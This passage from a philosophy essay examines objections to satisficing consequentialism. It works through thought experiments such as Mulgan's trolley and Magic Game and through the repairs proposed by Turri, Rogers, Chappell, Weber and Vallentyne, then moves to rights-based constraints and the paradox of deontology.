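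To protect Bob, the rule would have to consider him separately and forbid Mary to leave him worse off than he would otherwise have been. Whether an act is permissible could then depend on who caused the harm, even between acts with equally good outcomes. That may well be the right view, but it is not the pure consequentialism Slote wanted to keep.

Consequentialists can give the distinction a smaller role. In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell does not treat it as fundamentally important, but observes that people usually find it easier to refrain from interfering than to act. This explains why we often excuse those who fail to help. It does not excuse the person on the couch, who could stay where he is, or Mary, who can throw the heavy sandbag without sacrificing anything.

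Some omissions also seem wrong when doing better would take no more effort. In Mulgan's Magic Game, Achilles is locked in a room with a computer. The screen shows n, the number of people living below the poverty line. Typing in a number will raise that many people out of poverty and open the door. Any number takes the same negligible effort to enter. Achilles types in a fairly large number p, much smaller than n, and explains that saving p people in one day is good enough.

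Achilles makes nobody worse off and helps a great many people. Most readers will still agree with Mulgan that Achilles should have typed in n. Yet his choice closely resembles the warrior's wish. Mulgan points out that the warrior could also have asked the gods to help everyone else who was poor, but got nothing for them.

The warrior has not done enough good for others if "enough" means enough for each person, but both he and Achilles may have done enough if it means a large enough total. Suppose the required total is G, and raising one person out of poverty is worth g. If Achilles raises p people out of poverty, he has done enough once p × g reaches G, however many people remain poor. So even a satisficer who could limit the permission to omissions would have to accept that Achilles does nothing wrong.

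### Why a maximizer is in a stronger position

Maximizers can defend the murder in the transplant case by replying that it has the best outcome and that our intuitions about it mislead us. Slater observes that satisficers cannot defend what Mary does to Bob in either way, because by their own standard she had a better option. Our horror at the shooting matches their ranking of the outcomes, so they cannot dismiss it as confusion about what is best.

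Maximizing requires Mary to throw the heavy sandbag, as almost everyone thinks she should, but satisficing does not. Since satisficing also permits everything that maximizing permits, a satisficer has to defend the surgeon's killing as well as Mary's.

The comparison is awkward for anyone who adopted satisficing because they feared moral zeal. A zealot must believe that killing people serves some good, and we can sometimes stop him by showing that his plan won't work. Mary has no such belief to correct, because she already knows that Bob's death is unnecessary, and the rule still permits her to kill him.

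Chappell adds that permitting such acts conflicts with the purpose of satisficing, which he takes to be letting people do less than the best when the best would be too demanding. Mary could throw a sandbag with no sacrifice, so permitting her to shoot Bob instead doesn't spare her any burden.

### What a satisficer can say in reply

Slote offered two reasons for stopping at enough, at least in matters that concern only yourself: you may not need any more, or you may be satisfied with what you have. Mulgan looked for moral versions of these reasons and tested them on Achilles. Achilles does not personally need anyone else to leave poverty, but that does not excuse ignoring people who do need it. If he is satisfied with a world in which they stay poor, his satisfaction reflects badly on him. An ideal moral observer might be satisfied with such a world if nothing better were possible, but not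 when Achilles could have ended poverty by typing a different number. Mary has no better excuse, because Bob needs to stay alive whether or not she needs him to.

A satisficer may answer that people do not need a reason for everything they are permitted to do. You can pick one of two identical cans of soup without a reason for taking that one. Mulgan replies that picking makes sense here because the cans are effectively the same. If one option is better, you have a reason to choose it, and you need a justification for ignoring that reason. It may be enough that the difference is trivial, as with a slightly nicer cabin, but the difference is not trivial when Bob's life is at stake.

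A more promising reply is that shooting Bob is permissible but bad. Philosophers call such acts suberogatory. An example might be refusing to give up your seat so that two friends can sit together, since you have a right to the seat but insisting on it would be mean. Slater considers this reply in the related case of a donor who could save a second child by giving one pound more. He allows that a satisficer could give this reply, but still counts the result as a failing.

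The reply lets a satisficer criticize Mary, and it explains some of our discomfort. But the satisficer still has to say how bad the act is. If badness depends on how far the outcome falls short of the best, then shooting Bob, which falls short by one life, is less bad than throwing the light sandbag, which falls short by two. To rank the murder as worse, the satisficer must give weight to the killing itself or to Mary's motives, and explain why these affect how bad an act is but never whether it is permissible.

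If Mary was permitted to shoot Bob, it also follows that she violated no duty, and Bob could complain only that she had behaved badly. That criticism seems reasonable for someone who won't give up a seat but far too weak for a murderer.

Chappell distinguishes what an agent has most reason to do from what is permissible, but this distinction does not help a satisficer defend the threshold. He thinks maximizing correctly identifies what an agent has most reason to do, and he ties permissibility to what a competent, fully informed agent with adequate moral concern might do. A satisficer could use this distinction to say that Mary has most reason to throw the heavy sandbag but is not required to. However, no one with adequate moral concern would shoot Bob while the sandbag was available, so the shooting is impermissible in Chappell's sense. His distinction therefore gives the satisficer a reason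 to change the threshold.

Pointless harm occurs in ordinary life too, so the objection doesn't depend on contrived cases like Mulgan's trolley, which satisficers might also dismiss as too strange to count for much. Most people never have the chance to save ten lives by throwing a sandbag, but anyone who spoils a colleague's good work out of idleness, or cancels a harmless treat for no reason, prevents some good without gaining anything. A theory that permits this whenever enough good remains is mistaken, even if the harms are small.

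Bradley concluded that satisficers must find a version that doesn't permit people to prevent good gratuitously, and must also show that some problem requires satisficing. A distinction in Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* may help them find such a version. Some people turn down the better option because the good enough one already gives them what they want. Others want as much good as they can get, but sometimes accept less because the better option would mean giving up something else they care about.

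Slote defended people of the first kind, but his defence does not protect Bob. If the permission covered only people of the second kind, Mary could not use it, because the heavy sandbag requires no sacrifice from her. Turri, Chappell and Jason Rogers have each tried to repair satisficing by adding a condition of this sort. Bradley, writing after Turri and before the other two, argued that making the rule account for the agent's personal sacrifice does not save it.

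## Tying "good enough" to what the agent must give up

On Turri's condition, an outcome cannot be good enough if the agent could have brought about a better one without giving up anything of "appreciable personal importance".

If Mary gives up nothing by throwing the heavy sandbag, the best outcome she can reach without giving anything up is 11 survivors. Nothing less is good enough, so she may neither shoot Bob nor throw the light sandbag. The condition still allows satisficing in charity, because a person who gives away most of her income loses something important. Turri saw no interesting sense in which morality is too demanding if it requires people to do better when they can do so without any sacrifice.

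### The injured spine

Turri expected Mulgan to change the case so that Mary has an old spinal injury and knows that throwing the heavy sandbag would paralyse her. Throwing it would now harm her, so the condition no longer requires her to do it.

Turri replied that his condition is necessary but not sufficient. An outcome can meet it and still fall short for some other reason, so the changed case does not refute the theory. He also doubted that Mary has a duty to paralyse herself, since our intuitions become less clear when doing better involves a real sacrifice. He admitted that this left matters inconclusive and that it would be nice to have a sufficient condition too.

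The condition has a stranger consequence in this case than either reply suggests. If Mary's other options still require no sacrifice from her, the best outcome she can reach without one is the 10 survivors she gets by shooting Bob, and that sets the standard for what is good enough. Throwing the light sandbag leaves only 9 alive, so it is not good enough, and neither is doing nothing. Only paralysing herself and shooting Bob could then be permissible. A satisficer who adds a further condition to rule out the shooting must tell Mary to paralyse herself, as a maximizer might. Without such a condition, Mary may shoot Bob but may not throw the light sandbag, even though throwing it means letting two people die and killing nobody.

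### Bradley's version and Rogers's revisions

Satisficing would permit too much if it instead kept a fixed threshold and let an agent settle for it whenever the best act required a sacrifice from her. Suppose the injured Mary also has a medium sandbag that she can throw safely and that would save all but one passenger. With a threshold of 9, she would still be allowed to throw the light sandbag and lose two passengers, because the best act, throwing the heavy sandbag, would paralyse her.

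To close this gap, the rule has to compare the agent's act with every better one, not just with the best. Bradley considered such a rule, which he credited to a conversation with the philosopher Garrett Cullity. Roughly, an act that reaches the threshold is permissible if every better act would be worse for the agent. Bradley accepted that this rule does not permit anyone to prevent good gratuitously, because the agent always has some reason not to do better. He rejected it because that reason may be far too weak.

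Suppose Mary will inherit Bob's watch if he dies. Throwing the heavy sandbag is then slightly worse for her than shooting him, because she doesn't get the watch. Shooting him leaves ten survivors, which meets a threshold of 9, so Mary may kill Bob for his watch. The case is like Kagan's rich uncle example, but with a smaller inheritance.

Rogers (2010), in *In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism*, took up Bradley's challenge to find a version worth considering. He distinguished gratuitous prevention of goodness from inappropriate prevention, which is done for an insufficient reason, and wanted a rule that permits neither. One of his drafts permits a good enough act if every better act would reduce the agent's welfare. This draft fails in a case where Jack has three options and only the best seems permissible. The best act would reduce Jack's welfare, so the draft lets him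 choose a worse one.

In Rogers's next draft, a sacrifice counts as an excuse only if it is "comparatively significant", which deals with the watch case. He offers no formula for comparative significance and says that judgments about it will be largely intuitive.

Rogers's final version also considers how good the situation was before the act and how much work a better act would take. He counts work separately from sacrifice because effort need not leave anyone worse off. In one example, Trent is resting on a bench and could walk to a snack stand for a candy bar. Rogers thinks Trent is permitted to stay where he is, because the extra pleasure would be so slight compared with the trouble of getting up. If someone insists that the candy bar would make things appreciably better, Rogers replies that they should also think Trent ought to fetch it.

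According to Rogers, this version forbids Mary from shooting Bob if throwing the sandbag requires little or no sacrifice. The case of the injured spine is harder for Rogers because paralysis is a serious loss, and someone has to judge whether it is significant compared with Bob's life.

Mulgan had objected to Turri that such views are no longer consequentialist, because they define duties partly by what the agent must give up and not only by the outcome. Rogers answered that the agent's loss is itself part of the outcome. That is fair, but two acts with equally valuable outcomes may now differ in whether they are permissible, because the loss falls on the agent in one case and on a stranger in the other. A satisficer who accepts this abandons Vallentyne's principle that the value of the consequences fully determines what is permissible.

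### Chappell's constrained maximizing

Chappell wanted a simpler structure than Rogers's, so he applied satisficing to the agent's burden instead of the value of the outcome. The agent does the most good she can within a limit on the burden she can be required to bear. If she chooses to take on a greater burden, she does the most good she can at that level.

Let U(A) be the utility an act A produces. On the rule he calls Constrained Maximizing, A is permissible if and only if

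U(A) ≥ U(B) for every alternative B that is either acceptably burdensome or no more burdensome than A.

A case from the philosopher Joe Horton shows why the part about equal burdens matters. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can do nothing, save one child by letting your arms be crushed, or save both children by letting your arms be crushed. Losing your arms is such a great sacrifice that you may presumably do nothing. But if you do go in, it seems wrong to save only one child when the same sacrifice would save both.

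A rule that merely set a minimum would permit you to save one person, since saving no one is acceptable and saving one is better. Chappell's rule forbids saving only one, because saving both is no more burdensome. It also forbids the healthy Mary to shoot Bob, provided that using the heavy sandbag would be no more burdensome for her. The rule never permits gratuitous harm, because an agent may settle for a worse outcome only if bringing about a better one would burden her more.

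The same structure improves the account of supererogation. If going beyond duty meant producing more good than the threshold requires, a man could do it by leaning back in his chair, provided that staying out of the way did a great deal of good. For Chappell, an act that is best and involves no burden is required, so it doesn't go beyond duty.

### Willpower and blame

Bradley and Rogers treat burdens as losses of welfare, but Chappell thinks they are demands on the will. In one of his examples, you could save many lives by donating part of your savings, which you have never seriously considered doing. In another, you set up the same payment while sleepwalking and wake to find what you have done. Leaving the payment in place costs you as much money as making the donation would, but it demands less of your will because you only have to refrain from cancelling it.

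Similarly, a lazy person may know that going to the gym would make him feel better straight away and still find it hard to go. It's hard because he has to make himself go, not because going would lower his welfare. Chappell means this mental effort, not the physical effort of lifting weights.

Putting willpower in the place of burden gives his final rule, Willpower-Satisficing Consequentialism. Let W(A) be the willpower that an act takes, and let X be the effort ceiling, the most willpower that morality can require of this agent. Then A is permissible if and only if

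U(A) ≥ U(B) for every alternative B with W(B) ≤ max(X, W(A)).

A rule of this kind needs a way to set X, and Chappell takes his from a theory of blame. He relies on "quality of will" theories, which hold that we are right to blame people whose acts show too little moral concern. X is then the amount of willpower a particular agent, at a particular time, must be willing to exert for the general good to count as adequately concerned.

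The ceiling therefore differs between people. Chappell imagines starting out as a selfish jerk who needs a great effort of will to treat others decently. His ceiling is high, so the difficulty does not excuse him. If he later becomes more sympathetic and needs only a quarter of the effort to behave just as well, his ceiling also falls to a quarter. A person who wants to harm others for its own sake is not excused either, since nobody with that wish is adequately concerned. His ceiling is high enough to cover the effort of restraining himself.

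Chappell explains wrongness in terms of blame. We often explain blame by saying that someone acted wrongly, but doing both would be circular, so he doesn't explain blame that way. He thinks blame is the easier idea to grasp and has a natural dividing line, between blaming someone slightly and not blaming them at all, whereas acts only range from worse to better.

The account also gives Chappell an answer to the case of the rich uncle. His 2019 blog post on deontic pluralism describes an "otherwise devastating objection" to theories that permit people not to help but contain no constraint against killing, and he proposes to meet it with his explanation of why doing seems worse than allowing. Most people find it easy not to murder a relative and hard to give away $10,000, so an ordinary nephew must not kill his uncle, even if he may keep his own savings. The ceiling also helps with a nephew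 who has no conscience and loses nothing by the murder, against whom Scheffler's prerogative gave little protection. On Chappell's account, if such a man has to struggle with his greed, the struggle counts against him and raises what morality can require of him.

### Slater's recipe

Slater found a family of cases in which no value of X gives the right verdict. A critic might have thought that Chappell could always adjust X to get it, since he borrows X from a theory of blame and lets our judgments about X influence that theory in return.

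Slater's first attempt makes shooting Bob slightly easier than moving the heavy sandbag. Chappell can reply that we would blame Mary for refusing to move a sandbag to save ten lives, so the ceiling is at least high enough to cover moving it, and the shooting is wrong. Slater therefore needed cases in which nobody would blame the agent for doing nothing.

In his example, an agent can do nothing, spend 5 units of effort to produce 10 units of good, or spend slightly more effort to produce 10,000. The table uses 6 units for "slightly more" and shows the results of Chappell's rule with different ceilings.

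| Option | Effort | Good | X below 5 | X from 5 to just under 6 | X of 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | permissible | wrong | wrong |
| Do a little good | 5 | 10 | permissible | permissible | wrong |
| Do a great deal of good | 6 | 10,000 | permissible | permissible | permissible |

In the cases that interest Slater, we want to say that doing nothing is permissible and doing a little good is wrong. No column of the table has that pattern. A ceiling high enough to make doing a little good wrong also makes doing nothing wrong, because both are then worse than something the agent can be required to do.

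Suppose, for example, that the second child in Horton's building has a cold, which you would catch by touching him, so that saving both children takes very slightly more willpower than saving one. You may still do nothing, because saving either child would crush your arms. But Chappell's rule now also permits you to let your arms be crushed to save one child and leave the other to die to avoid catching his cold.

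In *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Weber (2025) gives a version that involves a killing. You are caught in a bear trap while a trolley rushes towards a group of people, and you can free yourself only by losing a leg. A heavy man stands on the nearer of two bridges, and a large sandbag sits on the farther one. Pushing either off its bridge would stop the trolley. You may stay in the trap, since losing a leg is too much to ask. If you do free yourself, hobbling to the farther bridge takes a little more effort than reaching the nearer one, so Chappell's rule permits you to push the man.

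This result conflicts with what Chappell wanted. He wrote that the ceiling should vary with the circumstances so that nobody may do just a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Weber objects that Chappell never explains how it could vary in that way, and the table shows why this would be hard to explain.

Slater's earlier objection to the rule was that it can be too strict. Suppose you could stay at home but decide to take your mother to lunch, and you choose your favourite restaurant instead of hers. If her restaurant would have produced slightly more happiness for the same effort, you have acted wrongly under the rule. Slater concedes that a consequentialist might accept this as a minor wrong. The bear trap case is harder to accept, because the agent kills someone to save himself a short walk.

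### Two amendments

Slater tried to repair the rule on Chappell's behalf. The problem seems to come from very fine distinctions of effort, which people can hardly detect even in themselves. His first amendment therefore says that an agent who goes beyond the ceiling must do as much good as possible at roughly the level of effort she has chosen. Saving a second child who has a cold takes roughly the same effort as saving one who doesn't, and a slightly heavier sandbag takes roughly the same effort as a lighter one. The amended rule therefore requires you to save both children and forbids you to shoot Bob.

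However, a small increase in a gift can move it into a different ballpark of effort. Suppose a donor feels that giving anything from £50 to £99 takes about the same effort, but that giving £100 is noticeably harder. A gift of £50 saves one child, each further penny brings a tiny benefit, and £100 saves two children. Giving £50 is wrong, because £99 would do slightly more good within the same ballpark. Giving £99 is permissible, even though it saves one child and buys him some nice toys when one more pound would have saved another child.

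We could tell the donor to look again from £99, where £100 is plainly within reach, but then she has to look again from £100 and from every sum after that. If each small increase does more good, the ballparks overlap all the way up and she may have to give an enormous amount. The demandingness objection was about this kind of step-by-step increase.

Slater's second amendment is more relaxed. An agent who exceeds the ceiling need not do the most good possible at that level, as long as no option of similar effort would do *significantly* more good. You may then take your mother to either restaurant. It is hard to say what "significantly" means, and Slater considers three answers.

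"Significant" might mean a large proportion of the good at stake. One death is a significant proportion when the trolley carries ten people, but perhaps not when it carries a thousand, so an agent would be allowed to shoot Bob if the trolley were full enough. A satisficer could reply that one death is significant however many people are on board. In that case, a person who has just donated part of her salary must give a few dollars more if they would save another life, and then a few more after that. Yet someone who does only the required minimum has done nothing wrong, a combination Slater calls the worst of both worlds.

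The remaining answer is to divide the extra good by the extra effort and count the difference as significant if the result is high enough. Slater thinks this looks very promising. If saving a second child means catching a cold, it does an enormous amount of good for the effort, so the agent must save him. Giving to a slightly more effective charity instead of one the agent loves may take a lot of effort for a small gain, so the agent may keep giving to the favourite.

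His objection to this answer depends on an unusual agent, who can reach a sandbag by one path or a gun by another, but will lose both legs either way. Because the sacrifice is so great, she may do nothing. But she hates Bob deeply, or has always dreamed of shooting someone in a situation like this. Turning towards the sandbag would take her vastly more willpower than turning towards the gun. The one life gained, divided by this large extra effort, gives a low figure, so her hatred of Bob makes it permissible under the rule to kill him.

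Chappell's treatment of malice does not obviously cover this case. He argues that a malicious agent would do better by restraining herself, and that the ceiling rises to require it. But if this agent restrained herself and stayed put, the passengers would die, which is a worse outcome than if she shot Bob. The ceiling would have to rise far enough to require her to take the path to the sandbag, and she would then have a duty to lose her legs that nobody else in her position has.

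He may have a better reply in his remark that difficulty counts only if it does not indicate a problematic quality of will. When comparing two options, he could disregard any effort that comes from malice. The paths would then be equally hard, and she would not be permitted to choose the gun. His stated rule does not do this, because it measures W(A) by the willpower the act actually takes.

Slater considers a broader fix of the same kind, which measures effort by what a typical person would need. A typical person does not long to shoot Bob, so the killing counts as wrong. Slater thinks this abandons the reason for caring about effort. Chappell had argued that we experience demands on our own will as moral demands, but the effort somebody else would need places no demand on the agent's will. The objection is weaker against the narrower proposal, which would still count an agent's own fear,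 fatigue and force of habit and exclude only her ill will.

### Weber's ratio

Weber accepts Slater's objections and attributes the problems to the ceiling itself. He doesn't think morality has an absolute limit below which every burden is acceptable and above which none is, and he gives a case against each half of that idea.

In the first, a billing error has left you with a spare bouquet. Your elderly neighbour would enjoy it a little, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. Taking it over needs far less willpower than any reasonable ceiling, so Chappell's rule makes it a duty. Weber thinks nobody could properly blame you for staying in your chair. In the second, you are fixed to a railway track and can avoid being crushed only by blowing up an express train full of passengers. Holding back takes immense willpower, surely more than any ceiling would require, but Weber thinks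 you must hold back.

Chappell can answer the second case if adequate moral concern includes a willingness to die rather than kill a trainload of people, because the ceiling would then be very high in that situation. But the ceiling would also depend on how much is at stake, which is most of what Weber wants.

Weber's own rule, ratio satisficing, drops the ceiling. Let b(A) be the burden of an act, whether measured in welfare or in willpower. An act A is permissible if no alternative that is equally or less burdensome has a better outcome, and if no better but more burdensome alternative B reaches the required rate of return, r:

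[U(B) − U(A)] / [b(B) − b(A)] ≥ r.

This rule can produce the pattern that was missing from the table. Moving from doing nothing to the best option yields 10,000 units of good for 6 units of effort, or about 1,667 per unit of effort. Moving from the middle option to the best yields 9,990 units of good for one unit of effort. If r is 5,000, the agent may do nothing but may not stop at the middle option. Likewise, in the bear trap case, a few more steps save a life, which is a very high return on the effort, so you must pass the man and go on to the sandbag.

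The rule can still demand a lot. If €50 saves a life and is worth giving, and each further €50 saves another, the rule may require a donor to give more than €1,000 when r is constant. Weber accepts that there is no upper limit but expects the demands to grow more slowly in practice, because losing €50 hurts more as a donor gets poorer.

He also notes that his rule has the same structure as Scheffler's prerogative, although he bases it on when blame is appropriate and not on giving the agent's interests special weight. The rule therefore has some of the same trouble with murder. Suppose r is one life for every 20 units of burden, and an agent's hatred of Bob makes the path to the sandbag 30 units harder for her than the path to the gun. The extra life is then not a sufficient return, and she may shoot him. Weber comments that the ratio Slater considered still included an absolute ceiling.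 Removing the ceiling makes no difference to this agent, because her excuse comes entirely from the comparison between the two paths.

One of Weber's own examples raises a similar difficulty. To show that common sense sets no limit on burdens, he imagines that you and a stranger both need a drug that the stranger has. You may not kill him for it, even to save your life. But if the two lives count equally and the murder has no further effects, one person survives either way. If you let the stranger live, you die without making the outcome any better, so ratio satisficing permits you to kill him. Weber's judgment that you may not kill him seems to rest on the stranger's right to his life and his drug, which the ratio leaves out.

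### When killing is the best act available

All these repairs concern agents who could do better without killing. The surgeon in the transplant case cannot do better, because killing the bystander leaves five people alive instead of one. Chappell's rule and Weber's both forbid an act only when a better one is available, so both permit the killing, whatever the values of X and r.

Whether these rules also require the killing depends on how hard the surgeon finds it. Let k be the willpower he needs to kill. Chappell's rule lets him refrain if k is above the ceiling. Otherwise it requires the killing, because refraining produces less good than something morality can ask of him. On Weber's rule, with burdens measured in willpower, he must kill if the four additional lives divided by k is at least r. Turri's condition gives much the same result, since one survivor is not good enough unless killing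 would make the surgeon give up something of appreciable personal importance.

Chappell accepts this consequence for trolley cases. He compares diverting a trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, with pushing someone to his death off a bridge to stop it. Most people find it much easier to divert the trolley. Depending on where the ceiling falls, he thinks a typical agent could be obliged to divert it, while pushing the person would be supererogatory. Even a committed utilitarian may be unable to bring himself to push, and Chappell's rule allows for that as it would for any other difficulty.

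Chappell's account makes no allowance for the thought that pushing someone to his death is wrong. He understands moral concern as concern for everyone's welfare, with no independent concern for constraints. He says that false moral beliefs may make a person less blameworthy but never make a worse act permissible. A surgeon who refuses on principle, but who could operate without much inner struggle, has therefore failed in his duty. If the struggle would be too great, he is excused from operating, though on Chappell's view he still has most reason to do it.

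Killing may be required even when it is not the best act available. In the case of Mary's injured spine, suppose that throwing the light sandbag would take 5 units of willpower, shooting Bob 40, and paralysing herself with the heavy sandbag 90. If her ceiling is 50, the best act she can be required to do is to shoot Bob, which leaves ten people alive. Throwing the light sandbag leaves only nine alive, so it is wrong, and she must either kill Bob or paralyse herself.

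The result would be different if Mary had a stronger aversion to killing. If shooting Bob took her 60 units of effort, it would be above the ceiling, so she would have no duty to shoot him and could throw the light sandbag instead. But her aversion cannot give Bob any claim against her, and she would still be free to shoot him, because ten survivors would be the best she could do with that much effort.

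## Adding a rule against using people

The direct way to protect Bob is to add a rule against killing him and let satisficing decide only how much good people must do. Vallentyne defends such a view in *Against Maximizing Act-Consequentialism*. He objects that maximizing demands too much and that it ignores constraints, and he uses satisficing to answer the first objection and rights to answer the second.

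### Vallentyne's combined view

Vallentyne sets out the case for maximizing as an argument with three premises: an act is permissible only if moral reasons support it best; the value of an act's consequences is always a moral reason; and, apart from possible constraints, that value is the only moral reason. A satisficer can reject the first premise by holding that an act needs only adequate support, or the second by holding that the value of consequences stops affecting what is permissible once they are good enough.

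A consequentialist needs a slightly different argument to show that the best act is always *permissible*, even when it involves killing someone. The argument is that an act is permissible if moral reasons support it best, and that the value of consequences is the only moral reason. It does not assume that people must do what is best. Vallentyne denies that value is the only moral reason. He argues that people also have rights, and that some rights take priority over good consequences because each person has a separate will and separate interests.

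His view therefore has two parts. Let P be the set of available acts that violate nobody's rights. An act a is permissible if and only if

a is in P, and V(a) ≥ T.

Vallentyne doesn't choose a formula for T, but it should depend only on the acts in P. If T were 80 percent of the best outcome of any available act, it would be 4 survivors in the transplant case, and refraining would not be good enough. Killing would violate the bystander's rights, so the surgeon would do wrong either way. If T is instead 80 percent of the best outcome the surgeon can reach without violating anyone's rights, T falls to 0.8 survivors, and refraining is permissible.

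The doctor with one dose of a drug also chooses between five survivors and one, but she can save the five without violating anyone's rights. Her threshold is therefore 4, so she must save them. The combined view gives the right verdict in both cases, which no threshold on survivors alone could do.

Vallentyne thinks the person a right protects should be able to waive it, whereas an impersonal ban on killing would forbid even voluntary euthanasia. On his view, a bystander who freely and knowingly offered his organs would have waived his right, so the surgeon could operate. He is inclined to think rights instead protect the interests of beings who cannot make such choices, including young children.

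### Using people and killing them

Many philosophers who accept constraints base them on a right not to be used without consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains how this right distinguishes the transplant from a trolley case. A bystander who diverts a trolley from five workers onto a side track, where it kills one, doesn't use that worker, because the five would have survived even if the side track had been empty. But the surgeon's five patients need the healthy man's body. If the side track looped back toward the five, and only the one worker's body could stop the trolley, diverting it would use him too, and the right would forbid it.

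A right against being used does not rule out killing from spite, since the killer isn't using his victim for anything. According to the encyclopedia, defenders of the right have to rely on consequentialist norms to condemn such killings. That works if the norms are maximizing, because a pointless murder makes the outcome worse, but not if they are satisficing. In a town of 1,000 people with a threshold of 990 survivors, an agent could kill ten people for no reason and still meet the threshold without using anyone.

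A satisficer therefore needs a broader constraint. Vallentyne suggests a right of bodily security, which forbids others to kill, strike or restrain a person. But this right also seems to protect the worker on the side track, so anyone who thinks diverting the trolley is permissible has to explain why doing so is an exception to it.

### Counting violations as bad outcomes

A consequentialist might hope to protect victims without a separate rule by counting violations of rights as bad outcomes. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He objected that minimizing violations, weighted by their seriousness, may require someone to violate rights. In his example, a mob is killing and burning its way through part of a town in response to a crime. If punishing an innocent man would calm the mob and so prevent worse violations, the theory requires someone to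 punish him.

Giving violations more weight does not solve the problem. An extra loss for each murder can stop a maximizing surgeon in the transplant case, but not an agent who can prevent several murders by committing one. Suppose each death counts as a loss of 1, each murder adds a loss of w, and other people will murder five victims unless the agent murders one. Killing gives −1 − w and refusing gives −5 − 5w. Killing is better by 4 + 4w, so a larger w strengthens the case for it.

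Someone who satisfices about violations does no better. Under the rule in the table, an outcome is good enough if it contains no more than a certain number of murders. If no option is good enough, the agent must choose the one with the fewest murders.

| Murders the rule tolerates | Murdering one person to prevent five murders | Refusing, so that others murder five | Murders the agent may commit when nobody else would commit any |
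|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | required | wrong | 0 |
| 3 | required | wrong | up to 3 |
| 5 | permissible | permissible | up to 5 |

The agent is allowed to refuse only if the rule tolerates five murders, but then she is also allowed to commit five murders herself on a day that would otherwise have none. Bradley's welfare floor for each person has a related weakness, since it is also a condition on outcomes and the agent may be unable to meet it whatever she does.

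Vallentyne describes a ranking that comes much closer to a constraint. Any outcome with a violation is worse than any outcome without one, and an earlier first violation is always worse than a later one. A maximizer with this ranking may not commit a murder now to prevent five tomorrow, but a satisficer may still commit some immediate murders unless the threshold is above every outcome that contains one.

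The part about timing is essential because, without it, the ranking would require each agent only to minimize their own violations. If Jones knew that he would later kill four people unless he killed Smith now, he would have to kill Smith. Vallentyne thinks this would minimize Jones's violations but fail to respect Smith as a separate person.

Nozick considered giving infinite negative weight to the agent's own violations but called such devices "gimmicky". He preferred to say directly that some acts may not be used as means to a goal, a rule that doesn't require anyone to choose a weight.

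### Why not minimize murders?

The rule seems odd to many consequentialists. In *Illustrating the Paradox of Deontology* (2016), Chappell asks why, if murder is so horrendous, we should not want as few murders as possible. This puzzle is called the paradox of deontology, after the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results.

Scheffler (1985), in *Agent-Centred Restrictions, Rationality, and the Virtues*, traced the puzzle to what he called maximizing rationality. On this view, if you want a goal achieved and one of two options is certain to achieve it better, it is rational to choose that option, other things being equal. People reason this way in many areas of life, so the puzzle also arises for those who don't already accept consequentialism.

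Scheffler was responding to the philosopher Philippa Foot, who had argued that there was no real paradox. For Foot, talk of better and worse states of affairs belongs to the virtue of benevolence, which has to work within the limits of justice. If justice forbids a killing, she thought, it makes no clear sense to say that the killing would lead to a better state of affairs. Scheffler replied that we understand this claim perfectly well, and that many moral dilemmas arise because violating someone's rights would produce better results. He added that the puzzle arises as long as we think that murders are objectionable and that fewer of them will happen if the agent commits one, even if we never compare whole states of affairs.

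Another reply is that each of us has a special responsibility for our own present acts, so my task is to avoid murdering anyone, even if others will then commit more murders. Giving people separate aims like this is not inconsistent. An egoist who thinks that everyone should pursue their own advantage does not contradict himself if his success means that fewer other people succeed.

Scheffler doubted that deontologists could argue as egoists do. Deontologists have to explain why a person should obey a constraint even when breaking it would benefit him. The natural explanation is that murder is objectionable from a moral point of view that goes beyond his own interests. But from that point of view five murders seem worse than one, so his reason not to murder appears to be a reason to minimize murders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people find it narcissistic to keep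 one's conscience clean while the world gets much worse.

The reply from the victim's standing avoids this complaint. Nozick observed that a person may reasonably accept some pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later. Society cannot likewise accept a loss to one member for the sake of the rest, because society is not a further person who bears the loss and enjoys the gain. When one person is harmed to benefit others, the victim gets nothing in return. Vallentyne similarly says that what matters is respect for persons, not for the constraint, so we cannot trade a violation of one person's rights against violations of other people's.

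The American philosopher Frances Kamm developed this idea further. She holds that moral prohibitions give people the status of being inviolable, as Richardson (2008) explains in *Discerning Subordination and Inviolability*. If it were permissible to kill one person to minimize killings, everyone would lack that status, including the five people who would be saved.

Critics can reply that the five are separate persons too, and that being owed rescue might also be part of having a high moral status. *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* argues that distinctions like that between doing and allowing harm do not matter to potential victims in the right way. People facing murder have as much reason to want to live whether the killer would be the agent or somebody else. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick slides from "to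 some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may mean that benefits to others do not fully make up for a victim's loss, but it doesn't follow that no benefit could justify that loss.

The victim-based reply does explain one exception that the appeal to the agent's present acts does not. Suppose Smith can avoid stealing $100 from Jones several times in the future only by stealing $100 from him now. Vallentyne concedes that it may be irrational to forbid this theft, because Jones both bears the loss and receives the benefit. If the point of a constraint is to stop us from harming one person to benefit another, it has no purpose in this case.

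A satisficer can answer part of the paradox without settling this dispute. If people do not always have to promote a goal as well as they can, they may sometimes refuse to commit a murder that would minimize the number of murders. But like Scheffler's prerogative, satisficing only permits them to refuse, whereas a constraint requires it.

### Constraints that give way

An absolute constraint would forbid killing one innocent person even to save a million. Nozick left open whether people may violate constraints to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". Threshold deontologists think people may violate a constraint when the consequences of respecting it would be bad enough. For example, they might say it is wrong to torture an innocent person to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand.

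In *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, the philosopher Anthony Ellis uses "cutoff point" for the point at which a constraint gives way. This differs from a satisficer's threshold, which marks when an outcome is good enough. Ellis quotes Thomas Nagel, who suggested the deaths of fifty innocent people as an example of an evil large enough to override the prohibition on killing.

A cutoff of fifty protects the bystander from a surgeon who wants to save five patients. It gives much less protection against political zealots, because they believe that their plans will benefit millions. Giving extra weight to each death does not stop them either. If the constraint multiplies the loss c from each of N deaths by M, a plan that produces a good of size G is permissible when

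G ≥ M × N × c.

For any value of M there is a G large enough to justify the killing, so the zealot's argument returns.

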